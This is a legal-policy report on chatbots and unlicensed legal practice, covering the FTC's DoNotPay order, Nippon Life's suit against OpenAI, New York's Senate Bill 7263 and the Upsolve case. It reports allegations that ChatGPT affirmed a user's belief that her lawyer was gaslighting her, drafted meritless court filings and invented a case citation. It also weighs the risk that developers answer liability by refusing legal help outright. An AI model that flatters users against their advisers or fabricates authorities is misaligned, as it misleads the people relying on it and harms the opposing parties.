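DoNotPay, founded by Joshua Browder, offered a subscription service that helped people appeal parking tickets and cancel subscriptions. It later claimed to do far more, calling itself "The World's First Robot Lawyer" and saying it let customers "sue anyone at the press of a button". *Who has standing to challenge robot lawyers?* (Tushnet, 2023) quotes a list of its services that included marriage annulments, defamation letters, restraining orders and living trusts.

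In January 2023 Browder announced a plan to have AI argue a speeding case in court. The defendant would wear an earpiece and repeat the software's words. Browder dropped the plan within weeks, saying that state bar officials had threatened prosecution. The plan would have tested the law on unlicensed practice unusually directly, because the program would have been supplying a litigant's arguments during a hearing.

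Jonathan Faridian, a customer in California, sued DoNotPay in March 2023, alleging that it practised law without a licence and that its documents were poor. No court seems to have decided the licensing question in that case.

MillerKing, a small Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay on behalf of law firms across the country, alleging false advertising and unauthorised practice of law. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel dismissed the complaint in November 2023 because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it. She would not assume that MillerKing had lost clients "just because DNP has gained them", according to the ABA Journal's *Judge tosses UPL suit against 'robot lawyer' DoNotPay*. A party must show its own injury to sue in federal court, which makes it hard for competitors to enforce licensing rules there. Many of DoNotPay's customers had probably never intended to hire a lawyer, so any firm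 would struggle to show that it had lost them.

### The Federal Trade Commission's case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can bring a case without having lost clients itself. In September 2024 it accused DoNotPay of deceptive advertising. Under US advertising law, a company must have reasonable evidence for a factual claim about its product before making it. The FTC therefore only had to prove that DoNotPay lacked such evidence when it said its legal documents were as good as a lawyer's. It didn't have to prove that the documents were bad.

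The FTC said DoNotPay had not tested whether its service performed like a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. According to Global Relay's *FTC finds "world's first robot lawyer" failed to live up*, its technology had not been trained on a comprehensive and current body of law. The website also attributed praise to the *Los Angeles Times*, but the words came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper hosts for young writers, as Andrew Ferguson (2024) points out in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

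The FTC also said that DoNotPay made two false or misleading claims: that it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, and that its general membership included features it lacked.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and to email everyone who first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, DoNotPay may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer, or like any other professional, unless objective tests by qualified people, using methods the profession accepts, support the claim.

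The FTC told the public that the emails would inform customers about the limitations of the legal features, but the text it prescribed barely does so. The text says that the FTC considered some advertising false or unproven and that DoNotPay has changed its advertising. It does not suggest having a lawyer review contracts or court filings the service produced, although some customers may still have been relying on these documents.

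Two privacy and technology groups asked the FTC for more. One wanted clear warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate, and the other wanted independent audits of the AI. The FTC refused both requests in its replies to public comments (*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, 2025), saying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough.

### Why the case settles nothing about licences

If DoNotPay hired experts to compare several hundred of its demand letters with lawyers' letters, and they found them equally good, it could probably advertise that result under the FTC's order. A state bar could still sue it for writing the letters without a licence. Dropping every claim that its letters match a lawyer's would satisfy the FTC, but DoNotPay might still be breaking state law if it kept writing them.

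Ferguson wrote that the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws and that his vote did not endorse the State Bar of California's claim that DoNotPay had practised law illegally. He doubted that "aggressive enforcement of lawyers' monopoly" would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice. Melissa Holyoak and the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, were also careful not to discourage cheaper alternatives to lawyers, and hoped that AI would make many services less expensive (Holyoak and Khan, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*).

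Ferguson also called DoNotPay's advice "wholly inadequate", which goes further than the main charge. The FTC's case about lawyer-level quality rested on the absence of testing and did not include an error rate, so we can't tell from it how often the documents didn't work for customers or whether those customers would have done better with a blank form.

### What advertising law can reach

Advertising law is well suited to a company that sells legal help and exaggerates its quality, because it covers implied claims as well as explicit ones and avoids the difficult question of what counts as practising law. State officials had used a similar approach before. In 2010 Washington's attorney general barred LegalZoom from comparing its prices with lawyers' fees unless it disclosed that it was no substitute for a law firm, according to *LegalZoom Settles with Missouri* (Blackman, 2011). This kind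 of rule also addresses the concern of the critics in Texas who worried about a warning label on a box that promised to replace a lawyer.

It is much weaker against a general assistant whose developer advertises no legal service. The developer may have made no claim of lawyer-like quality to test, even if millions of people use the product for legal problems. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), OpenAI boasted that ChatGPT had passed the bar exam. If ChatGPT did pass, the FTC would have to show that consumers understood this claim about a test as a promise about their own cases. Since October 2024, OpenAI has also told users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT for legal advice, which would make such a promise harder to prove.

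Advertising law also sets no minimum standard for the advice itself. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline from a free chatbot can lose their home without ever having seen an advertisement.

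## Nippon Life v. OpenAI: is ChatGPT practising law?

Unlike the government's case against DoNotPay, which depended on what the company had advertised, a case against the maker of a general assistant has to depend mostly on what the chatbot does. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago over help that ChatGPT allegedly gave Graciela Dela Torre, who had already settled a claim against the insurer. Kalish calls it one of the first cases about whether AI-assisted legal papers are the unauthorised practice of law. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. The request was still pending on 9 October, and there seems to have been no ruling by early December.

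### The settlement and the chatbot

Nippon Life (2026) gives this account in its complaint, and OpenAI has not yet had to answer the factual allegations. Dela Torre had disability insurance through an employer, Nippon Express USA. The insurer paid her benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow from August 2019. It stopped in November 2021, and she sued with the help of lawyers. In the January 2024 settlement, Dela Torre took a payment, gave up all claims connected with the policy and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring the same claim again.

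A year later, on 3 January 2025, she wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement might rest on errors and missing documents, and that she wanted to challenge it. Probst replied four days later that there were no such errors, that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened. She allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted, or manipulated into doubting her own judgement, and ChatGPT allegedly answered that she was. She then dismissed her lawyers and carried on with the chatbot's help.

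Some commentators go further than the complaint. Curtis-Ives (2026) writes in *ChatGPT on trial* that ChatGPT advised Dela Torre to fire her lawyer, but Nippon says only that she fired her lawyers as a result of the chats. Nippon also paraphrases the chats instead of quoting them, so nobody outside the case can tell whether ChatGPT warned her that reopening a settled case rarely works.

Later that month Dela Torre filed a motion to reopen the case. Nippon Life says ChatGPT drafted it. The motion was correctly based on Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs reopening a closed federal case. But Dela Torre's complaint was that her own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and the motion cited Rule 60(b)(3), which covers misconduct by the opposing party. If ChatGPT chose Rule 60(b)(3), it produced a misgrounded citation. The judge denied the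 motion on 13 February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

By then she had started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon says she raised the same claims she had given up in the settlement.

Reports give different totals for her filings. According to the complaint, she followed the motion to reopen with 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. In the second case, she had filed 44 motions and similar requests by March 2026, along with 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. One document appears in both of the second case's lists, so the total across the two cases is 87. Curtis-Ives's figure of 74 leaves out the requests for judicial notice.

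Nippon attributes all of these papers to ChatGPT. Its best evidence is that Dela Torre told the court that ChatGPT was designed to help people like her. It also points to matching phrasing and layout, including a scales-of-justice icon, and to a citation that places *Carr v. Gateway* on a page where no such case appears. When asked about *Carr*, ChatGPT gave the same false citation. This is good evidence that she used ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how much of each document the chatbot wrote.

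### What Nippon has to prove

| Claim | What Nippon has to show |
|---|---|
| Interference with a contract | A valid contract, OpenAI's knowledge of it, intentional and unjustified inducement to break it, a resulting breach, and a loss |
| Abuse of process | An ulterior motive and an improper use of court procedure, which OpenAI helped with |
| Unlicensed practice of law | Legal work done in Illinois without a licence |

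Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation, about what it says the filings cost it, and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to declare that OpenAI broke the Illinois licensing law, to stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre, and to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The ban would matter far more to everyone else than the money. Illinois courts define legal practice to include preparing court papers and, in general, "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Under a broad order, ChatGPT might have to refuse a tenant in Chicago who asks how to answer an eviction suit.

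The contract claim looks weakest on inducement. By Nippon's own dates, Dela Torre told Probst that she wanted to challenge the settlement four days before she consulted ChatGPT, so the chatbot did not give her the idea. Nippon's better argument is that she would have stopped after Probst's reply if ChatGPT had not drafted the papers, because a layperson with injured hands could not have filed so much alone. That is plausible, but making a breach easier is not obviously the same as inducing it.

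Nippon also cites *MDY Industries v. Blizzard*, a 2010 appeals decision, to argue that a developer can be liable for software that leads users to break a contract. The software in that case was a bot that played World of Warcraft automatically, against the game's terms. ChatGPT, by contrast, has many other uses, and nobody suggests that OpenAI built it to undo settlements.

To support its abuse of process claim, Nippon Life says that Dela Torre wanted revenge. It describes a subpoena that gave the insurer five days to produce surveillance records in a case that had closed a year earlier. When Nippon's lawyer, Justin Wax Jacobs, got extra time after an accident, Dela Torre asked the court to make him prove his injuries. (Wax Jacobs is also one of the lawyers on the complaint against OpenAI.) A judge could well find these filings abusive. But Nippon must also connect OpenAI to them, and none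 of the four decisions it cites for holding helpers liable comes from an Illinois court.

National Law Review understates what this claim requires when it suggests that Nippon need only prove that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings. Nippon's own summary of the law refers to people who "knowingly participated" in the abuse or who advised it. OpenAI can surely foresee that some users will file bad motions, but this is different from knowing that a particular user is filing them out of spite.

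### Two Illinois statutes

Kalish explains that Illinois has two laws on unlicensed practice. Under the Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s, "no person" may practise as a lawyer without a licence from the state's supreme court. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 bans corporations from providing legal services. The 1917 law is the obvious one to use against a company, but Nippon sued only under the Attorney Act.

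That choice gives OpenAI an argument it would not otherwise have. Curtis-Ives thinks the core legal question is whether a law about a "person" applies to OpenAI, since a chatbot cannot join a bar, face discipline or sign a court paper. Nippon can answer that it is suing the company, and that companies are persons for most legal purposes. But the Attorney Act refers to someone "holding himself or herself out" as a provider of legal services, which sounds like it means a human being. The legislature also passed a separate law for corporations in 1917, which suggests it did not think the older one was enough.

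Using the 1917 law would not have been enough for Nippon to win. OpenAI could still argue that it provided software and that Dela Torre produced the documents. Older cases on legal software give Nippon some support, because the courts considered how much of the content the program chose, and ChatGPT allegedly chose most of it.

A court would almost certainly find that a person who did the same work was practising law. Kalish writes that if a friend had given Dela Torre this help, the case would be open and shut. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, reaches the same conclusion from *Togstad v. Vesely*, a Minnesota decision on when a person who gets advice from a lawyer becomes a client. *Togstad* is an odd authority for this, because it concerned a licensed lawyer's duties. The Illinois definition of practising law is enough, since preparing court papers for someone else is central to it.

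Nippon may also have no right to sue over unlicensed practice. The part of the Attorney Act that it quotes makes such practice contempt of court and does not mention compensating the other side in a lawsuit. Nippon also invokes the power of federal courts to discipline nonlawyers who practise before them, but that power belongs to judges. The court could therefore dismiss the licensing claim without deciding whether ChatGPT practised law.

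A ruling in Nippon's favour at this stage would not settle the question either, because Nippon would still have to prove the facts it alleges. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that those facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim.

### Tool or actor

OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT is not a person and does not have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. OpenAI also says that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use a tool to do it, and that any bad arguments were her responsibility and a matter for the judge in her own cases.

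Nippon replied that product-liability law makes a company responsible for its tools. This answers the argument that OpenAI can't be responsible for a tool, but it doesn't help much with the claims Nippon brought. Interference with a contract requires intent, whereas a manufacturer can be liable for a defective ladder without intending anyone to fall.

The two sides also dispute intent. OpenAI says that ChatGPT predicts likely words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. Nippon replies that the intent was OpenAI's own, as shown by how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring of conversations. The complaint describes this monitoring, which includes automated filters and human reviewers, but does not allege that anyone at OpenAI read these chats or that a filter flagged them. There is no particular reason to expect a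 system that looks for harmful content to flag chats about a disability settlement.

Nippon supports its argument about intent with *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), which argues that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what happened in someone's mind. Courts attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and they enforce contracts against people who claim to have been joking. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as interference with a contract, knowing that harm was substantially certain can be enough, even if the person didn't want it. OpenAI answered that intent depends on whether the AI "desired" the outcome. If Gervais and Nay are right about tort law, that is a stricter test than courts usually apply.

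The paper's experiment helps Nippon less. Gervais and Nay told an AI agent to set up a working server, then caused failures, for instance by removing software it needed or corrupting its settings. In 50 trials the agent often changed its method but never switched to a different goal. Courts treat such persistence as a sign of purpose in people. But in the Chicago case Dela Torre was the one who kept going after each setback, and an agent that sticks to the goal it was given looks rather like a good tool. Nippon has made an argument similar to the paper's, based on an OpenAI incident report that described AI agents as pursuing a goal.

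Nippon's case fits better with another of Gervais and Nay's factors, which is whether a developer designed its system so that people would trust and rely on it. A chatbot that takes a user's side against their lawyer might be an example, if Nippon's account of the chats is accurate. Even then, Gervais and Nay would attribute the intent to OpenAI, not the chatbot, so Nippon would still have to show what OpenAI knew about this contract.

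### Whether OpenAI contradicts itself

OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT "advances access to justice in courts". Kalish accuses the company of contradicting itself by claiming that its models do great legal work while insisting that they only predict words.

The charge is partly fair. A tool can be helpful without having any intent, as a book of standard forms is. OpenAI's quoted statements also call ChatGPT a helpful tool and research aid, which is more modest than Kalish's version. But the access-to-justice argument is hard to reconcile with the statement that ChatGPT doesn't use "any degree" of legal skill. ChatGPT is more useful than a form book because it can turn someone's story into a legal argument. We would call this legal skill if a person did it, and licensing laws restrict this kind of work.

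Dela Torre is also a poor example of someone shut out of the legal system. She had lawyers, and one of them answered her within four days. The access-to-justice argument is much stronger for people outside this lawsuit, such as tenants who have never had a lawyer and would lose a source of help if Nippon got its order. The right to represent oneself also does not extend to whoever helps, as the Florida case over Brumbaugh's typing business showed.

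### What the developers' terms say

OpenAI says users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as a substitute for professional advice. Its usage policy also forbids "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Nippon Life says that OpenAI added this ban on 29 October 2025 and that nothing in its terms stopped people from using ChatGPT for legal work before then. Nippon argues that the change shows OpenAI knew about the problem and waited too long.

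This timeline is probably wrong. OpenAI did revise the policy that day, but its stated purpose was to have one set of policies for all its products, according to the change log reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* with a print date of 3 October already contains the clause, though OpenAI may have posted the new text before it took effect. Archived screenshots from March 2025, described in PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded*, are better evidence because they show the same kind of restriction. *No, ChatGPT hasn't added a ban on giving legal and health advice* (November 2025) also found the new clause similar to the previous policy.

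An older restriction would help OpenAI argue that it had warned users, but it would also mean that OpenAI had known for longer that people used ChatGPT this way.

After the revision, a rumour spread that ChatGPT would no longer give legal or medical advice. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, denied it. "Model behaviour remains unchanged," Singhal wrote, adding that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand legal and health information (quoted in Kanchwala, 2025, *No change in our terms*). FindLaw also expected the models to keep giving users what they ask for.

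Models have done forbidden legal work, judging by Escher and colleagues' audit, in which even the most cautious one did so in about a fifth of its responses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra is a partial exception because it tends not to commit to legal conclusions. OpenAI's usage policy is a rule for customers, and its models don't follow it unless OpenAI also trains or programs them to.

The clause may not cover someone like Dela Torre. It bans the "provision" of advice, which seems aimed at a business or an unlicensed adviser who uses ChatGPT to advise others. A woman asking about her own lawsuit isn't advising anyone, and she doesn't need a licence to represent herself.

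Lawyers who have read the policy mostly see it as protection for OpenAI. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* describes the revision as an attempt to limit liability. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen says the aim was to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. But a contract with the user doesn't bind the user's opponent, so the policy can't stop Nippon from suing.

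Anthropic's position has some of the same tension as OpenAI's. When prosecutors in the *Heppner* case asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it said it did not, but Anthropic compares Claude in its written principles to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. If Nippon won on the licensing claim, Anthropic would have reason to worry about Claude in Illinois.

### When the user's opponent sues

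If ChatGPT's advice was bad, Dela Torre was the person licensing laws were meant to protect from it. She lost her lawyers and spent a year on filings that, if Nippon is right, had no chance of succeeding. Yet she is not a party to the case. She has told a court that ChatGPT helps people like her, and one of the orders Nippon wants would take that help away.

Nippon's loss is still real, because a company has to read and often answer each motion, however bad it is. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) presents the case as a warning to other businesses. Unlike the law firm that sued DoNotPay, which lost because it could not show any harm of its own, Nippon can point to its legal bills.

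The usual remedy is to ask the judge to sanction the litigant or restrict further filings. Nippon may have tried something similar, because in its complaint against OpenAI it once calls the document "this Counterclaim", which suggests that part of the text was first written as a claim against Dela Torre. But she describes herself as poor and would probably never pay $300,000. OpenAI easily could, which makes it an attractive defendant but isn't a reason to hold it liable.

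In *The practice nobody licensed*, Mixon (2026), the managing attorney at a California appeals court, worries about the opposite outcome. If nobody is responsible when AI practises law, Mixon warns, "we might be abolishing our profession". But in a case like this, the self-represented litigant is responsible to the judge for what they file. Users who follow bad advice are the ones left without protection.

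A suit by the user would address that problem more directly. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The alleged victim in that case is the person who took the advice. In a legal equivalent, the plaintiff might be someone who lost a home after a chatbot gave them the wrong deadline, and the court would have to consider how good the advice was. Nippon's case gives a court much less reason to consider that, because an opponent can face large legal costs even when the chatbot's advice is good.

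If opposing parties could sue the developer whenever a chatbot helped someone file a weak motion, developers would have a strong reason to refuse legal help to everyone. They would face claims from the insurers and landlords on the other side, but would rarely hear from people the chatbot had helped.

### The product-design reading

Eran Kahana, a lawyer who writes for Stanford Law School, thinks the right question is whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly, not whether ChatGPT practised law. In product-liability law, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by choosing a reasonable alternative. Under Kahana's alternative, fixed rules would stop the chatbot from drawing legal conclusions about a user's own situation, the chatbot would state which jurisdiction's law it does not know, and independent reviewers would vet it before release.

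This has some advantages. A court would not need to decide whether software can be a "person" or have intentions. It would look at the chatbot's design, so its answer would apply to other users as well, and OpenAI could not escape it by pointing to its terms. Courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, which makes product claims difficult, but Gervais and Nay say that courts have begun to treat AI chatbots as a matter of product design, as in a Florida case against the chatbot company Character.AI.

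Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* draws further support from two verdicts against Meta in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children, resulting in $375 million in penalties. A California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for negligent design that had caused addiction. Meta had invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but the courts let the design claims go ahead.

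Kahana overstates the likeness between the three cases by calling their legal setup identical. The Meta cases were about harm to the people using the product. Nippon did not use ChatGPT, and its complaint contains no claim for negligence, defective design or consumer deception. Nippon would have to amend the complaint to add one. Illinois courts also generally don't allow product-liability claims for purely financial losses such as legal fees.

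The proposed design would also make a chatbot refuse to draw any conclusion about a user's own case, so it could not tell the person with the expired work permit which deadline applied. The refusals would protect Nippon from some bad motions but leave many other people without answers that current models can often get right.

A less drastic alternative would have suited this case better. According to Nippon, Dela Torre told ChatGPT that she had signed a settlement and that her lawsuit was closed. A well-designed assistant could have told her which rule applied while also explaining that courts rarely reopen such cases, that filing the motion might break the agreement, and that her lawyer's answer was probably correct even if she disliked its tone. Without the chat logs, we can't tell whether ChatGPT did any of this.

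## Ban, license or allow: the choices before US states

The judge in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* has to apply a statute from the 1800s to a chatbot, but state legislatures and supreme courts can write new rules. They can ban chatbots from giving legal advice, license or supervise the companies behind them, or allow the advice and rely on warnings and lawsuits to limit the harm. New York has come closest to a ban, but its bill now covers much less than early commentary suggested.

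### New York's Senate Bill 7263

The first version of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), which Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in April 2025, would have barred companies from letting their chatbots give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. It covered law, engineering, optometry and many other professions. Anyone harmed could have sued for provable losses (actual damages), and could also have recovered legal fees if the company had broken the rule wilfully.

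The bill's title mentioned only chatbots "impersonating" professionals. Bloomberg Law's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the text covered far more than that and left courts to guess what information chatbots could lawfully give. The law firm Perkins Coie also warned, in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, that much would depend on how courts read words such as "substantive" and "practice".

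In May 2026 the New York State Senate narrowed the bill. The new text would forbid an operator to "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be unlicensed practice if a person did it. Users could no longer sue. Only the state attorney general could, and the court could order the operator to stop, impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day and grant any other remedy it thinks appropriate. Penalties for a month of violations would come to at most about $450,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. Someone who lost a home on the advice of a chatbot posing as a lawyer would get nothing unless the court ordered compensation as one of those other remedies.

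Both versions require a notice that the user is talking to an AI, but neither treats it as a defence. The amended version adds an exception for users who intentionally get round the company's terms or safeguards. It is unclear whether this covers someone who innocently types "act as my lawyer", which is a common way to start a chat.

The amended bill treats companies as knowing that chatbots are not allowed to practise law, so a company also could not plead ignorance of that rule. It could still argue that it did not know its own chatbot was posing as a lawyer. The attorney general would have to run a website for complaints, and a complaint passed on to the company would make that argument harder.

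The first version of the bill expressly covered government entities, but the amended one does not mention them, a change that has had less attention. A court that built its own chatbot for tenants would probably now be outside the bill.

Neither version is law. The amended bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). Four days earlier, the Assembly's matching bill had reached the final stage before a vote. Lawmakers passed other AI measures, including one on companion chatbots, before adjourning that week, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). On 20 November, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) still listed the bill in the Rules Committee. The two-year session ends in December, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in January.

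### Three answers to a debt question

Suppose a debt collector sues someone in New York, who asks a chatbot how to respond. The state provides a one-page answer form with a box for each common defence, including that the creditor sued too late. The table compares three hypothetical replies.

| Chatbot's reply | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| "If a creditor sues too late, you can raise that as a defence. The form has a box for it." | Allowed | Allowed |
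| "You last paid in 2012, so tick the box for the time limit." | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| "I'm a New York attorney. Tick the box for the time limit." | Forbidden | Forbidden, if the company knowingly permitted it |

The first reply is safe because New York courts let anyone explain the law in general terms. The first version of the bill did mention "information", but only information that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. A cautious company might have blocked such replies anyway.

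The second reply applies the law to one person's facts. The amended bill would apparently cover it only if the chatbot also posed as a lawyer. A court could decide that a chatbot impersonates a lawyer whenever it gives the kind of advice lawyers give, but under that reading the amendment would have changed very little.

The second reply could still be illegal. New York law already lets the attorney general sue "any person, partnership, corporation, or association" for practising law unlawfully in the state. Unlike the Illinois statute that Nippon chose, this law names corporations, so the state may not need a new one to sue a chatbot company over its advice. It would still have to persuade a judge that the company, not the user, was doing the legal work.

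A notice at the top of the page would not protect the company if its chatbot gave the third reply. But a chatbot that says in the conversation that it is not a lawyer probably isn't impersonating one, so the amended bill deals with a fairly narrow kind of deception. A chatbot can be open about what it is and still miss facts, rely on outdated rules or give advice that courts have forbidden.

The first version might have worked more like a liability rule than the ban it appears to be, because its only stated means of enforcement was a suit for actual damages. If the chatbot told the debtor to tick the right box and the case ended, the debtor would have had no loss to sue over. But the bill let "a person" sue, not just a user, so a debt collector who lost because of the chatbot's good advice might have tried to claim that loss, as Nippon is now trying to recover its legal bills.

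### Other states and the organised bar

Other states have mostly started with therapy. Illinois passed a law in 2025 against AI therapy, Nevada restricted claims that an AI can provide mental health care, and Utah set disclosure and privacy rules for mental health chatbots. None of these three laws is about legal advice. The law firm Dechert warned that the first version of New York's bill could expose some companies to more liability than comparable measures elsewhere, because it covered so many professions and let individuals sue.

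Most bar association guidance on AI is for lawyers. The American Bar Association's main opinion on the subject, from 2024, explains how a lawyer who uses AI should protect clients' confidential information and check the output. Bar groups have said less about people who have no lawyer and use a chatbot instead.

In its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the New York State Bar Association's committee on AI supported the first version of Senate Bill 7263 and agreed that companies should pay for damage when their chatbots break the rules on professional practice. But it disliked putting lawyers, interior designers and land surveyors in one bill. It wanted the legislature to go profession by profession, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights are most directly at stake.

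The legislature largely ignored that advice and kept the full list of professions. It also kept a rule that the AI notice must be as large as the largest text on the website, which the committee thought impractical. The memo is not the whole association's policy. It also came four months before the amendment, so it doesn't show whether the committee would support the narrower bill.

Lawyers campaigned for many of the licensing laws, so a bar committee that backs limits on a competitor invites suspicion. The memo only modestly supports that suspicion. The committee did not ask for law to come first, and several of its edits were about fonts and definitions. However, it did not discuss what a debtor without a lawyer should use if chatbots stopped answering.

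### *Upsolve v. James*

Any state that bans legal advice from chatbots will face the argument that such advice is speech protected by the First Amendment. The most important recent case on this argument involves human volunteers. Upsolve, a nonprofit, began with a free online tool for filing for bankruptcy (Hickey, 2026, *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*). It then planned to train volunteers, called Justice Advocates, to help New Yorkers with the form for answering a debt-collection lawsuit.

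The Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025) describes why people need legal help. Debt collection accounts for about a quarter of the lawsuits in New York's state courts, and in 70% to 90% of these cases the defendant never responds and loses by default. The form for answering these suits was meant to help defendants, but its boxes include legal terms such as "laches", "unconscionable" and failure to "mitigate damages". Reverend John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx who wanted to volunteer, produced a petition from 114 people who wanted free legal advice from him.

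Upsolve sued the attorney general, Letitia James, in January 2022, before she had acted against it. Both sides agreed that Upsolve's volunteers would break New York's licensing law, because they would tell particular people whether and how to answer a lawsuit. In May, Judge Paul Crotty issued an injunction that let the programme run while the case continued.

The case has depended on how strictly courts should review the law. If a law restricts speech because of its topic or message, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test few laws pass. If the restriction does not depend on topic or message, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Crotty applied strict scrutiny and thought New York would probably lose.

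In September 2025 the Second Circuit agreed with him that legal advice is speech. New York had argued that it was regulating the mental work of applying law to facts, which comes before anyone speaks. The judges replied that the state would presumably not object if the volunteers worked out the advice but never gave it to anyone.

But the court found the law content-neutral. It applies equally to those who advise creditors and those who advise debtors, and it depends on the purpose and setting of the advice, not the view expressed. The judges cancelled the injunction and sent the case back for the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny.

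The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, answers the point about neutrality well. In their *Brief for Amicus Curiae Cato Institute in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants and Reversal*, Berry and Greenberg (2026) point out that a volunteer may advise a debtor on financial ways to manage a debt, but commits a crime by explaining the debt's legal implications. The two conversations could have the same listener and purpose, and differ mainly in topic.

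In March 2026 a new judge, Lewis Kaplan, dismissed the case without hearing evidence (*Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, 2026). According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), he thought the state's interest was especially strong where people are being sued and may rely on bad advice. He also found the law fairly narrow, because Upsolve could publish its whole training guide online, including when to raise each defence, and was only barred from telling a specific person which boxes to tick.

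For now, Upsolve's volunteers have to stop giving advice. The Institute for Justice (2026), the law firm that represents Upsolve, promised to appeal, and the case has returned to the Second Circuit. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, the important question there is whether the state needs evidence that Upsolve's advice harms anyone.

### What *Chiles v. Salazar* changes

The Supreme Court refused to hear Upsolve's case on 30 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group’s Free Speech Suit* (2026). The next day it decided another case about what professionals may say. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who offers only talk therapy, challenged a state ban on "conversion therapy" for minors. The law let her support a young client's gender transition but not help one who wanted to change their sexual orientation or gender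 identity.

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that a Colorado law discriminated between viewpoints, so the lower courts should have reviewed it much more strictly. The majority refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection, or to let a state turn talk into "conduct" by calling it treatment.

This helps Upsolve a little. *Chiles* relies on a 2010 case in which the Court applied strict scrutiny to a law that stopped lawyers and others from giving expert advice to certain foreign groups. Upsolve can argue that courts should apply the same scrutiny to restrictions on its volunteers' advice.

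But New York does not tell volunteers which view of a debt to take, and according to the official summary of *Chiles*, licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, not a professional's point of view. Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the decision dramatically shrinks the power to limit what professionals say. That may be right for licensed professionals, but Upsolve's volunteers have no licence, so the Second Circuit could follow *Chiles* and still rule against them.

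We also can't infer much from the refusal to hear Upsolve's case. Kaplan had already dismissed the suit by then, so a petition about the old injunction was no longer a very good way to decide the question.

### From volunteers to software

A New Yorker could download Upsolve's training guide, upload it to ChatGPT with the court papers and ask which boxes to tick. Publishing the guide is lawful, and people may represent themselves. But the reply would be the individual advice that Kaplan said the volunteers could not give. He was relying on readers to apply the guide to their own cases, whereas the chatbot would apply it for them.

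He draws the distinction mainly because people tend to rely on individual advice, and that reason applies to chatbots too. Schneiders and colleagues found that people in Britain were at least as willing to act on ChatGPT's legal advice as on a lawyer's.

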